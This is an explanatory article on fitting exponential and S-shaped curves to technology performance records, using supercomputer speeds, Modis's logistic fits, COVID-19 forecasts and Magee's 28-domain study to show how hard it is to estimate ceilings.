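# Fitting exponential and S-shaped curves to long records of technical performance

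## Performance records and the curves fitted to them

Technology forecasters often use trend extrapolation. They collect dated measurements of a technology's performance, fit a curve to them, and extend the curve past the last measurement. Such a set of measurements is called a performance series. Typical examples are transistors per chip and computations per dollar. The two most common curves are the exponential and the logistic. An exponential grows by a constant percentage per year and has no upper limit. A logistic curve, commonly called an S-curve, starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The two can be almost impossible to tell apart over the measured period yet give very different forecasts beyond it. The forecast therefore depends heavily on decisions about what to measure and how to fit the curve, which the finished graph does not show.

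### Early history

The oldest of the laws still in use, Wright's law or the experience curve, relates cost to cumulative output rather than to time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the points lay along a straight line, which meant that each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost by about the same percentage. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, dates the idea's use in military procurement to at least a decade earlier. He adds that Wright offered three explanations for the pattern and was careful not to call it a learning curve.

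Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted his data against time. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he explained that adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost of each one and then raises it, because more of the chips come out defective. The number of components at which the cost per component is lowest was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore extended this doubling to 1975, which gave 65,000 components. He had only five data points, by EEJournal's count, and they went back only to 1959. Moore later recalled having "blindly extrapolated" the trend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015).

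Moore's 1965 projection that the number of components per chip would double every year held up over the next decade. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, checked it against the chips made in that period and attributed much of the gain to denser circuits, whose lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometers to 5. Moore also slowed the projected rate to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*), which reduces the projected increase over ten years from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold. Later writers extended "Moore's law" to the general hypothesis that a technology's performance or cost changes exponentially with time.

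S-shaped curves entered technology management largely through the consultant Richard Foster, who in 1986 described performance as a function of research effort. Early investment produces little improvement, because researchers are still learning and many attempts fail. Progress per unit of effort then increases, and it declines again as the technology nears its limits. Foster's horizontal axis was effort, whereas Wright's was cumulative production and Moore's was time. A curve that is S-shaped when plotted against effort may not be S-shaped when plotted against time, because a firm that keeps increasing its spending can keep performance rising long after each dollar has begun to produce less improvement.

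### A record of supercomputer speeds

The speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers are a convenient example because the record is long and its compilers explained their choices. Since June 1993, the TOP500 project has published a list of the 500 fastest machines twice a year. The speeds below are in floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) per second, or flop/s, and the prefixes giga-, tera-, peta- and exa- increase in steps of a thousand. Most of the speeds come from the project's history of its leading machines (TOP500). Frontier's is from *Fastest supercomputer by year* and LineShine's is from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The last column is calculated from neighboring rows.

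| Date | Fastest machine | Speed | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.068 teraflop/s | 1.0 years |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | 35.86 teraflop/s | 1.0 years |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.026 petaflop/s | 1.2 years |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.86 petaflop/s | 1.0 years |
| June 2018 | Summit | 122.3 petaflop/s | 2.7 years |
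| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.102 exaflop/s | 1.3 years |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | 4.0 years |

Over the whole 33 years, the record speed rose about 37-million-fold, or 70% a year. Any curve fitted to this table depends on several decisions made in compiling it.

Compiling a performance record starts with deciding what counts as part of the technology. In the 1980s the German computer scientist Hans Meuer counted supercomputers, which then meant vector machines from a few makers. Smaller vector machines and massively parallel designs soon made the count meaningless. In 1993 Meuer and Erich Strohmaier dropped the fixed definition and listed the 500 fastest systems of any kind, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, define a technology by the purpose an artifact serves together with the physical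 phenomenon it uses. By that definition, music by mailed CD and music over the internet are separate technologies, although both deliver albums.

A slowdown can appear or vanish depending on how much of a machine the analyst counts as the technology. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) found that performance grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008, after which the growth of the slowest machine on the list dropped to 1.55-fold. In machines without special processors, performance per processor socket grew at a steady 1.45-fold a year throughout, but growth in the number of sockets per machine fell from 1.29-fold a year before 2008 to 1.07-fold afterwards. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.87 before 2008 and 1.55 afterwards, close to the observed totals. An analyst could therefore fit a single exponential to performance per socket,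 but would need a change of slope in 2008 to fit the performance of whole machines.

The next decision is which metric to use. The list ranks machines on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. Its editors chose Linpack because it had many more documented results than its rivals, and they required measured speeds because vendors quoted wild estimates for machines that barely ran. Linpack uses a fixed formula to count operations, so the rules bar algorithms that would need fewer. By design, the series therefore excludes progress from such algorithms. The choice of metric also affects the rankings. LineShine, first on Linpack in 2026, came fourth on a test that permits lower-precision arithmetic, with less than half of El Capitan's score. Growth rates seem to depend less on the metric than rankings do. Strohmaier and colleagues fitted growth of 1.89-fold a year to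 the top machines and 1.85-fold to winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for real scientific applications.

An analyst must also choose between the frontier, meaning the best performance achieved up to each date, and some wider set of products. The table above shows a frontier series, which moves in steps. The Earth Simulator, for example, was almost five times as fast as its predecessor and then led five lists in a row. The performance of the 500th machine follows a smoother line, but its growth slowed from 2008, whereas the frontier kept doubling about once a year until 2013. Since 2015 the 500th machine's performance has risen from 165 teraflop/s to 2.66 petaflop/s, only about 29% a year. A frontier also depends on which machines are entered. LineShine was previously unlisted, and in the November edition of TOP500 (2026) the top ten was unchanged and only 27 systems were new, the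 fewest on record.

Then there is the horizontal axis. Calendar time has the practical merit that a forecaster knows its future values, although nothing improves merely because a year has passed. Wright's law uses cumulative production instead. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) writes it as

performance = B·Q^w,

where Q is the number of units made so far and B and w are positive constants. With w = 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts cost by 20%. To forecast with it, one must first forecast production.

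Choosing time or cumulative production as the axis often makes little difference, because Moore's and Wright's laws often coincide. If cumulative production Q grows exponentially at rate g, Q^w grows exponentially at rate w·g, and Wright's law becomes Moore's. With production growth of 30% a year and w = 0.32, cost falls about 8% a year under either law. Consistent with this, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Magee, Basnet and colleagues, in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), prefer time as the axis where the data span many designs over a long period, and think experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory, the case Wright studied.

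### The exponential and its doubling time

An exponential trend has the formula

y = A·exp(kt),

where y is performance, t is time, A is the value at t = 0 and k is the growth rate. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln y = ln A + kt, which is the equation of a straight line with slope k. For this reason analysts plot such series on a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Performance doubles each time kt increases by ln 2, so the doubling time is ln 2/k, or 0.693/k, and it is the same everywhere on the curve.

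Published growth rates are usually annual percentages, which have to be converted to the rate constant k. Growth of 40% a year means exp(k) = 1.4, so k = ln 1.4 = 0.336 and the doubling time is 0.693/0.336, or about 2.1 years. It is easy to use 0.40 as k by mistake, which gives 1.7 years. Conversely, a doubling time of 7 months means 12/7 = 1.71 doublings a year, so performance grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3, each year. This is an increase of roughly 230%.

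### The logistic and other forms

The logistic curve is

y = M/(1 + exp(−α(t − t0))).

M is the ceiling and α sets the steepness. The date t0 is the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest and y is half of M. The percentage growth rate is α(1 − y/M), so it starts near α and falls toward zero as y approaches M.

Well before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than 1 that the formula reduces to M·exp(α(t − t0)), an exponential with k = α. Even when performance has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic is only 10% below this exponential, a gap that ordinary scatter can easily hide. Early data determine α and the product M·exp(−αt0), but not M and t0 separately. Ceilings are notoriously hard to estimate in advance because a low ceiling approached soon and a high ceiling approached later produce nearly the same early data.

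Three other curves appear in the literature. The Gompertz curve, y = M·exp(−b·exp(−ct)), also levels off at M but is asymmetric, with its inflection point at 37% of M and a long, slow approach to the ceiling. A power law in time, y = A·t^n, has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate, n/t, keeps falling. It plots as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. In a hyperbolic curve, y = C/(T − t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y becomes infinite at the finite date T. No real performance measure can become infinite, so a hyperbolic fit can at best describe a period of faster-than-exponential growth that must end before T.

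### Performance and adoption

"S-curve" is also the standard name for the curve of a technology's spread through a population. The share of households that own a telephone, for example, follows an S-curve with a known ceiling of 100%, whereas the ceiling on a technology's performance is not known in advance. Modis, who by his own estimate has made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits, holds in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that logistic growth requires something that multiplies and a limited niche for it to fill. Buyers of a new product fairly obviously meet that condition, but it is much less clear what multiplies, or what fills up, when chips get faster. Modis also accepts a logistic fit if the data already follow a large section of the S, but that does not help a forecaster whose data have yet to bend.

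Both kinds of curve can describe the same technology over the same years. Benson and Magee treat performance as exponential and adoption as S-shaped, and they propose that adoption takes off at about the time the new technology matches the performance of the one it replaces. They tested this by comparing internet music with mailed CDs and internet video with mailed DVDs, measuring performance as the amount of media delivered per dollar. Both cases supported the idea, but two cases from the same industry are limited evidence.

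*Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a systematic review of trend extrapolation (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), excluded studies of adoption because they address a different question. But several of the studies it kept fitted curves to counts of patents or publications, which measure activity in a field rather than performance or adoption. A Gompertz curve that forecasts fuel-cell patents well is little help in predicting how good fuel cells will be.

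Cumulative totals can mislead in a related way. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue and got very different forecasts. Fitting the cumulative revenue amounts to assuming that the company's sales will eventually dwindle to nothing, and Modis concedes that choosing between the two fits is a matter of judgment.

### Fitting on raw values or on logarithms

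The usual way to fit any of these curves is least squares, which means finding the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the data points and the curve. The result depends heavily on whether the gaps are measured in raw units or in logarithms.

Suppose a curve misses both the first and the last speed in the supercomputer record by 10%. In raw units, the miss is about 6 gigaflop/s in 1993 and 220 million gigaflop/s in 2026. After squaring, the later miss counts more than a quadrillion times as much. A raw fit could be wrong about the 1993 machine by a factor of a thousand with hardly any penalty, so it is in effect a fit to the last few points. In a fit to logarithms, the two misses count equally, because a difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio. Raw least squares suits errors of constant absolute size, while log least squares suits errors of constant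 percentage size, which are nearly always more plausible in a series that spans several powers of ten.

Taking logarithms also has a drawback, because it gives a doubtful early measurement the same weight as a careful recent one, and in a logistic fit the recent points are the ones that show any bend. An analyst can set the weights by hand, ideally from the known uncertainty of each point, but Modis points out that these uncertainties are rarely available. He runs several fits with different weights and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, because in his experience fitting programs tend to give ceilings that are too low. This may well be sensible, but it makes the result depend partly on the analyst's expectations.

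### Choosing between forms

Most published fits come with an R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared gaps between the data and the curve to the sum of squared gaps between the data and their average. In a series that climbs steeply, nearly all the variation comes from the climb. Any curve that also climbs will capture most of that variation, so R² will be high even when the curve has the wrong form.

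The supercomputer record shows how little a high R² guarantees. The frontier grew about 1.94-fold a year from 1993 to 2013 and 1.38-fold a year from then until 2026 (see table). A single straight line fitted to the logarithms of an idealized series with exactly those two rates has an R² of 0.98. Yet the line is nearly five times too high at the last point, and if the later rate persists, it will be more than forty times too high ten years later. The correlation of 0.99 that Strohmaier and colleagues report between Linpack records and Gordon Bell winners is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two series that both grow by 85% a year or more for two decades will correlate strongly even if they differ in other ways, so the closeness of their fitted growth rates is better evidence of similarity.

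A higher R² for a logistic than for an exponential is also weak evidence that the logistic is the better model. The logistic has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and with a high enough ceiling it can match any exponential arbitrarily closely. Its best fit to the same data on the same scale therefore cannot be meaningfully worse.

Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter. With n data points, p parameters and a sum of squared gaps S, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) for a least-squares fit is n·ln(S/n) + 2p, and a lower score is better. With 30 points, the logistic's extra parameter improves the score only if it reduces S by more than about 6%. The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2p with p·ln n, which raises that threshold to about 11%. Both scores are comparable only between fits to the same version of the data, so the AIC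 of a raw fit cannot be compared directly with that of a log fit. In these simple forms, both criteria also assume that the gaps are independent of one another, but in technology records they often are not, because a series that gets ahead of its trend tends to stay ahead for years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models this persistence by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Where gaps persist, 30 points hold less information than 30 independent ones, and the criteria can overstate the evidence for the curve with the better score.

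The more direct test is to fit each form to the earlier years only and score its predictions on the later ones. Tsai and colleagues required such a test, with a stated measure of error, among their conditions for including a study. Of the 327 articles they read in full, 25 met all the conditions. The familiar curves did not always predict best in those studies. One team fitted data on passenger aircraft from 1960 to 1998 and predicted performance up to 2010. Equations that linked the progress of aircraft to that of their engines predicted better than both the logistic and the exponential. Other tests are too small to support firm conclusions. For example, one on the efficiency of white organic light-emitting diodes had only ten observations to split between fitting and testing.

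The withheld period also has to be long enough. If it falls entirely on the early part of a logistic, an exponential will predict it about as well as a logistic will, and may do better because it has one fewer parameter to estimate.

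## How early simulated data reveal a ceiling

Simulations are a good way to measure the uncertainty in a logistic curve's ceiling when it is estimated from early data, because the analyst chooses the true ceiling and can check every fit against it.

### Two ceilings with the same early record

Early data determine the product M·exp(−αt0), the height of the early exponential at t = 0, but many pairs of ceiling M and midpoint t0 give the same product. For example, a ceiling ten times higher gives the same product if the midpoint is later by ln 10/α, which is 3.3 doubling times.

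Suppose a technology's performance at first doubles every year. It could be following an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 10, or one with a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 13.3.

| Year | Exponential, no ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 6.25 | 5.88 | 6.21 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
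| 8 | 25 | 20 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 90.9 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 97 | 762 |

A logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling about 3.2 doubling times before its midpoint. At that point it is 10% below the exponential that matches its early growth. The lower curve gets there late in year 6, after performance has grown a hundredfold. Until then, a 10% measurement error is larger than the difference between a curve with a ceiling of 100 and one with no ceiling.

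In practice the bend stays hidden for longer, because the analyst has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential with a doubling time of 1.02 years instead of 1.00 passes within 4% of all eight yearly values from year 0 to year 7 on the lower curve, so slightly slower growth accounts for most of the bend. More measurements help by averaging out the noise, but they help much less when errors persist from year to year.

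The same algebra shows how fast the uncertainty about the ceiling shrinks. If E is the value of the early exponential at some date, y is the value of the logistic at that date, and M is the ceiling, then 1/y = 1/E + 1/M. If an analyst knew E exactly, they could therefore calculate M from a single measurement of y. The next table gives the estimated ceiling when the true ceiling is 100 and the measurement of y is off by 10%.

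| True performance when measured | Implied ceiling if measured 10% too low | Implied ceiling if measured 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | none |
| 10 | 47 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 64 | 183 |
| 50 | 82 | 122 |
| 90 | 89 | 111 |

In the first row, a measurement 10% too high lies above the exponential, so no ceiling fits it. Early on, a measurement slightly too low cuts the estimated ceiling by half or more, while one slightly too high can make it impossible to fit a ceiling at all. By the midpoint, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by only about 20%.

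### Debecker and Modis's simulations

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis used simulation to study the uncertainties in logistic fits. They generated artificial histories along known S-curves, added random deviations, and fitted a logistic to each history to see how well it recovered the original curve. They varied the number of data points, the size of the errors and the share of the S-curve that the points covered. In his book *Prediction* (1992), Modis recalls more than 40,000 fits, but the published study, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), reports about 35,000.

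The study's main product was a set of look-up tables and graphs. Given the error on each data point and the length of the historical record, a forecaster can read off the uncertainty in M, α and t0 at a chosen level of confidence. The forecaster can do this before fitting a curve, and can also see how much a longer record or more precise measurements would reduce it.

By the study's rule of thumb, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. That margin is close to the range of 82 to 122 in the table above. In 2007 Modis put the confidence level for about the same case at 95%. He also warned that forecasters usually quote margins of error with 68% confidence, so a forecast advertised as accurate to 10% will miss by more than that almost a third of the time.

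Debecker and Modis also found that the errors in the parameters are correlated. The slower the fitted growth, the higher the ceiling tends to be. The exponential with a doubling time of 1.02 years is the extreme case, in which a slight reduction in the growth rate removes the ceiling.

The rule is hard to apply to a real technology because it requires knowing that the data cover half of the curve. Debecker and Modis knew this for their artificial histories. A forecaster can only estimate it from the fitted ceiling, and Modis's 2007 version of the rule refers to half of the *fitted* S-curve. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current level, which makes data that stop well short of the midpoint appear to have just reached it. The forecaster may therefore give a 20% margin of error for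 a ceiling that is wrong by a factor of ten.

Sandberg and his co-authors show the same bias in the date of the midpoint. They simulated a contagion and refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the true midpoint, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast, so the forecasts repeatedly predicted that growth was about to slow.

### When the slowdown is not logistic

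Debecker and Modis generated their data from logistic curves, so their tables do not account for the risk that the logistic is the wrong curve. In principle this risk is severe. A logistic has three parameters, so three exact measurements are enough to identify it, but only if the analyst already knows that the curve is a logistic.

To show this, Sandberg and colleagues write growth as

y′ = k·H(y)·y,

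where y′ is the rate of change of y, k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as performance approaches the ceiling. For the logistic, H = 1 − y/M. Damping begins immediately, which is why even early data contain a faint trace of the ceiling. They then consider a damping factor that stays at 1 until performance reaches half the ceiling and only then declines. The curve is an exact exponential up to that point. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential stretch could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

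Some limits on technology plausibly have no effect on progress until designs come close to them. If so, a steady exponential trend is no evidence that the limit is far away. A good logistic fit to such a trend would not show where the limit is either, because the fitted ceiling would come from the choice of curve.

### Modis's case for logistic fits

Modis answers this problem with theory. He regards the logistic as a natural law of growth under competition. Simple models of such competition do produce the logistic's damping factor, 1 − y/M, which is the share of the niche still unfilled. This gives the forecaster a reason other than goodness of fit to choose the logistic.

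The argument also holds only if the "species" filling the niche is stable. Modis thinks an S-curve describes the Soviet Union better than the United States, because the Soviet Union began at a definite date and its mix of cultures changed little, whereas immigration kept changing the United States. A performance record spanning several generations of a technology looks more like the American case.

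Modis also holds that no niche in nature has ever stayed partly filled "under natural circumstances". He counts as natural every kind of event that occurred during the period the data cover. When marketers objected that a competitor might launch a powerful new product, he asked how often competitors had done so in the past. If they answered "many times", the data already reflected such launches and the forecast stood. A nuclear war, however, would be a valid reason to doubt it.

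This is a sensible account of what any extrapolation assumes, but forecasters can also use it to excuse the method's failures. In his 1992 book, Modis wrote that the theory of growth in competition is fundamental, so deviations must be explained by how someone used the model and should not cast doubt on the model. A forecaster who follows that advice will learn little from a series of bad forecasts.

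Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low after ten years, although he had applied his usual correction for low ceilings. When two critics, Golden and Zantek, publicized the error, he replied, correctly by his tables, that it was smaller than the expected error at 95% confidence with data accurate to 10%. But the error was in the direction of the bias he had tried to remove, and a single forecast cannot show whether he had removed enough of it. Assuming 10% accuracy may also be optimistic. When he returned to his curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that some of the old figures had been revised by as much as 80%.

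Uncertainty about ceilings also underlies Modis's long dispute with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. As *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts, Modis's work on complexity supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil saw an exponential in the long record of human progress, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil responded that they disagreed only about how long the curves would take to level off, but data from before the midpoint cannot settle that question. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) shows both curves fitted to the same 27 milestones of growing complexity. The fitted logistic reaches 50.1% of its ceiling in 1990, the date of the next milestone, whose complexity is not yet known. The midpoint may really fall near that date, but a fit biased toward placing it at the present would give the same result.

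### A parallel from epidemic forecasting

Epidemics offer a quick test of such forecasts, because the cumulative number of deaths first grows almost exponentially and then levels off within months. In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, released a forecast of COVID-19 deaths that drew attention at the White House. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, describe how it worked. The IHME fitted cumulative deaths with the formula

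D(t) = (p/2)·(1 + erf(α(t − β))),

where p is the final death toll, β is the date of the inflection point, α sets the steepness and erf is the error function, which is S-shaped. Like the logistic, this curve is symmetric about its midpoint. Most places were still on the early part of the curve, so the modelers took their initial assumptions about the timing of the peak from Wuhan, the only city where they could observe a complete outbreak.

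On March 27 the IHME model's central forecast for New York was 10,243 deaths, with an upper limit of 26,444, but 31,125 people had died there by June 22. The national forecasts were also much too low. According to Shefrin (2020), in *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, on April 15 the IHME projected 60,308 American deaths, and on May 4 it projected 134,475, but the actual number had passed 200,000 by mid-September.

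Some of the national error arose because states relaxed their restrictions in May. But the model also failed over periods too short for policy to matter. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared its forecasts for the following day with the deaths that states recorded. On each day from March 30 to April 2, the actual number fell outside the model's 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states, when it should have done so in about 5%. Later versions in April did better on this test, but mostly because their intervals were wider, and their central forecasts were no more accurate.

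Much of the problem came from using a symmetric curve. Deaths declined more slowly after the peak than they had risen before it, so the curve left out many of the later ones. On April 17 the IHME switched to a weighted sum of 13 curves with peaks two days apart, which could follow a slow decline, and its forecasts improved. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) describes a similar earlier mistake, in which a symmetric bell curve fitted to American AIDS cases from 1981 to 1987 put the peak too early and seriously underestimated the epidemic.

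Allowing for asymmetry does not solve the ceiling problem, however. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020) used the Richards curve, an S-curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry. They estimated that the final number of American cases would be 1,760,569, but by mid-September there were more than six million confirmed cases.

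Even perfect early data can leave an epidemic's course uncertain. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spanish cases up to March 29 and found only a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak. The peak came around April 18, possibly helped by stricter measures that began on March 30. The researchers then repeated the exercise with complete, noise-free data generated by the model itself, using only the growth phase. The fits still allowed widely different futures, including a 3% chance of control in a simulated epidemic that was not under control.

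In their model, a lockdown that is too weak bends the curve for a while, and then exponential growth resumes at a lower rate. A strong enough lockdown produces a similar bend at first, so even a clear slowdown in the data does not establish that a ceiling is near. The slower growth of supercomputer speeds after 2013, for example, could be the approach to a ceiling or a change to a slower exponential.

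### What outside knowledge adds

Outside knowledge of the growth rate helps somewhat. Sandberg and colleagues tested this with a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. They estimated the ceiling from five noisy measurements, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, so a method that ignored the data would have given an average of exactly 1. The estimates also varied more across trials when the growth rate was known.

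Knowing the ceiling helps far more. The logistic can then be rearranged as

ln(y/(M − y)) = α(t − t0),

which is a straight line in t with only two unknowns. In the earlier example, performance in year 5 is 3.03. If the analyst knows that the ceiling is 100 and that performance initially doubles every year, this one value puts the midpoint five years ahead, and a measurement error of 10% moves it by only about two months.

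Doubling the assumed ceiling delays the midpoint by about one doubling time, and multiplying it by ten delays the midpoint by 3.3 doubling times. If the slowdown is logistic, an engineer who knows the ceiling only to within a factor of two can therefore estimate roughly when growth should slow, but the final level of performance remains uncertain by a factor of two.

Physics sometimes supplies such a limit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the power of the wind for sailing ships and the transmission capability of copper wire as examples. But these limits apply only to a particular design. Wind does not limit steamships, so it is a poor ceiling for a record of the fastest ships of any kind. A physical limit is also only an upper bound, and rising costs may stop progress well below it.

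Knowing that a limit exists is not enough to predict when growth will stop. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, and forecasters had long production records to work with. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasters, some using S-curves, also predicted an imminent peak, but Sandberg and his co-authors reported in 2021 that production had kept rising. These forecasters lacked a reliable figure for how much oil could eventually be extracted at an acceptable cost.

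When no such figure is available, Sandberg and his co-authors suggest treating any ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound. The exception is growth that meets strong resistance almost from the start, where the estimate is more likely to be too high.

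## How well exponentials fit many technologies

To find out which curve real technologies follow, researchers have fitted the same type of curve to performance records from many technologies. Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, did much of this work with various co-authors. They found that an exponential fits almost everything they measured, with growth rates from about 1% a year to more than 60%. Other researchers reanalyzed some of the same data and concluded that the growth rates had been rising.

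### Information and energy over a century

*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) sorts technologies by what they do (transform, transport, store, exchange or control) and what they act on (matter, energy or information). A battery stores energy, for example, and a telephone cable transports information. Technologies that serve the same function go into one series, so the series for information storage runs from punched cards through magnetic tape to optical disks. Koh and Magee compiled six series for information in 2006 and added eight for energy in 2008. Most begin in the nineteenth century.

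Most of Koh and Magee's metrics divide an output that users want by a resource it requires, such as space, weight or money. Energy storage, for example, is measured in watt-hours per liter, per kilogram and per dollar. Koh and Magee fitted an exponential to the record-setting points in each series.

| Function | Information metric | Annual rate | Energy metric | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
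| Storage | Data per unit volume | 20.8% | Energy per liter | 3.7% |
| Storage, with cost | Data per unit volume per dollar | 26.2% | Energy per dollar | 3.1% |
| Transport | Bandwidth | 18.9% | Power × distance | 13.2% |
| Transport, with cost | Bandwidth, adjusted for cable length and cost | 19.1% | Power × distance per dollar | 4.3% |
| Transformation | Calculations per second | 36.8% | Power per liter of engine | 4.6% |
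| Transformation, with cost | Calculations per second per dollar | 30.9% | Power per dollar | 6.4% |

Information technology improved faster in every row, by factors between about 1.4 and 8.5. These differences compound, so over a century, growth of 3% a year multiplies performance by 19, while growth of 20% a year multiplies it by about 83 million.

The trends mostly continued when one technology replaced another. Energy stored per kilogram rose fairly steadily from lead-acid batteries to lithium-polymer ones. Alternating-current power lines showed signs of leveling off, but high-voltage direct-current lines took over and performance kept rising. Koh and Magee concluded that S-curves describe the spread of technologies well but not their capability. This goes further than their statistical test, which compared the exponential only with a straight line. Even allowing for their caution that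 the two equations are hard to compare, the exponential fit power × distance much better, with an R² of 0.93 against 0.18 for the straight line. But the test does not show whether a logistic or a superexponential would fit better still.

One of the series did seem to level off. Engine power per dollar grew by an average of 6.4% a year between 1896 and 2002, and the exponential fit has an R² of 0.74, but there was very little progress in the last 60 of those years. Koh and Magee plausibly suggest that fuel economy, quieter running and emission controls had added to the cost of engines, which did keep improving in other ways. A forecaster who extended the early trend in the 1940s would have been badly wrong, and nobody could guess the slowdown from the average rate and the R² alone.

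### The 28-domain study

Koh and Magee's categories were too broad for energy. Energy per kilogram rose by 14.8% a year in capacitors but by only 2.8% in batteries, so no single rate describes "energy storage". In a 2014 working paper and a 2016 article, Magee and colleagues used a narrower unit, the technological domain, which is defined by both a function and the body of knowledge behind it. Batteries and capacitors are therefore separate domains. The study covered 28 domains and, according to Basnet and Magee's *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), 73 metrics.

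The working paper argues that earlier studies had been too loose about the unit of analysis, the choice of metrics within it, the relations between possible horizontal axes, and the quality of the data. Using the domain as the unit of analysis resolves the first problem. On the choice of metrics, Benson and Magee (2015) explain in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* that a metric should measure how well the domain performs its function and include the factors that influence a purchase. Their example for solar panels is watts per dollar. A product does not score higher on this kind of metric merely because it is bigger.

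The published series do not always meet that standard. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains one series per domain, including two added later. The aircraft series multiplies the number of passengers by speed, so a larger plane counts as a better one. Processors are measured in transistors per die, which also rises if the die gets larger. The choice of metric can greatly change the measured rate of improvement. In Koh and Magee's data, power transmission improved by 13.2% a year on the metric that ignores cost and by 4.3% on the one that includes it, although they considered their cost estimates unreliable.

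To ensure data quality, Magee and colleagues required a high R² and also screened each fit with confidence intervals based on two statistical tests. The extra screening is sensible because many of the series are short. The 30 released series contain 398 observations, an average of about 13 each. The fit for fuel cells has an R² of 0.99 but is based on only five points.

All 28 domains passed the screens for an exponential trend over time. Every r² exceeded 0.7, and half of the domains in the later set of 30 had an r² above 0.92. The next table, based on Triulzi and Magee's data, lists the five fastest-improving of the original 28 domains, the five slowest, and two well-known ones in between.

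| Domain | Metric | Published rate | Increase per year | Doubling time | Points and years in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 65.1% | 92% | 1.1 years | 13, 1988–2002 |
| Wireless telecommunication | Throughput | 50.4% | 66% | 1.4 years | 15, 1970–2009 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | Resolution per second per dollar | 47.5% | 61% | 1.5 years | 6, 1980–2006 |
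| Semiconductor memory | Transistors per die | 43.2% | 54% | 1.6 years | 20, 1959–2007 |
| Industrial stereolithography (3D printing) | Composite of speed, size, precision and cost | 37.6% | 46% | 1.8 years | 5, 1991–2006 |
| Processors | Transistors per die | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years | 12, 1972–2006 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 9.5% | 10% | 7.3 years | 35, 1968–2009 |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 7.0% | 7% | 9.9 years | 13, 1970–2004 |
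| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 5.7% | 6% | 12 years | 24, 1896–2002 |
| Incandescent lighting | Light per dollar | 4.5% | 5% | 15 years | 9, 1883–1990 |
| Milling machines | Power relative to error | 3.4% | 3% | 20 years | 6, 1939–2012 |
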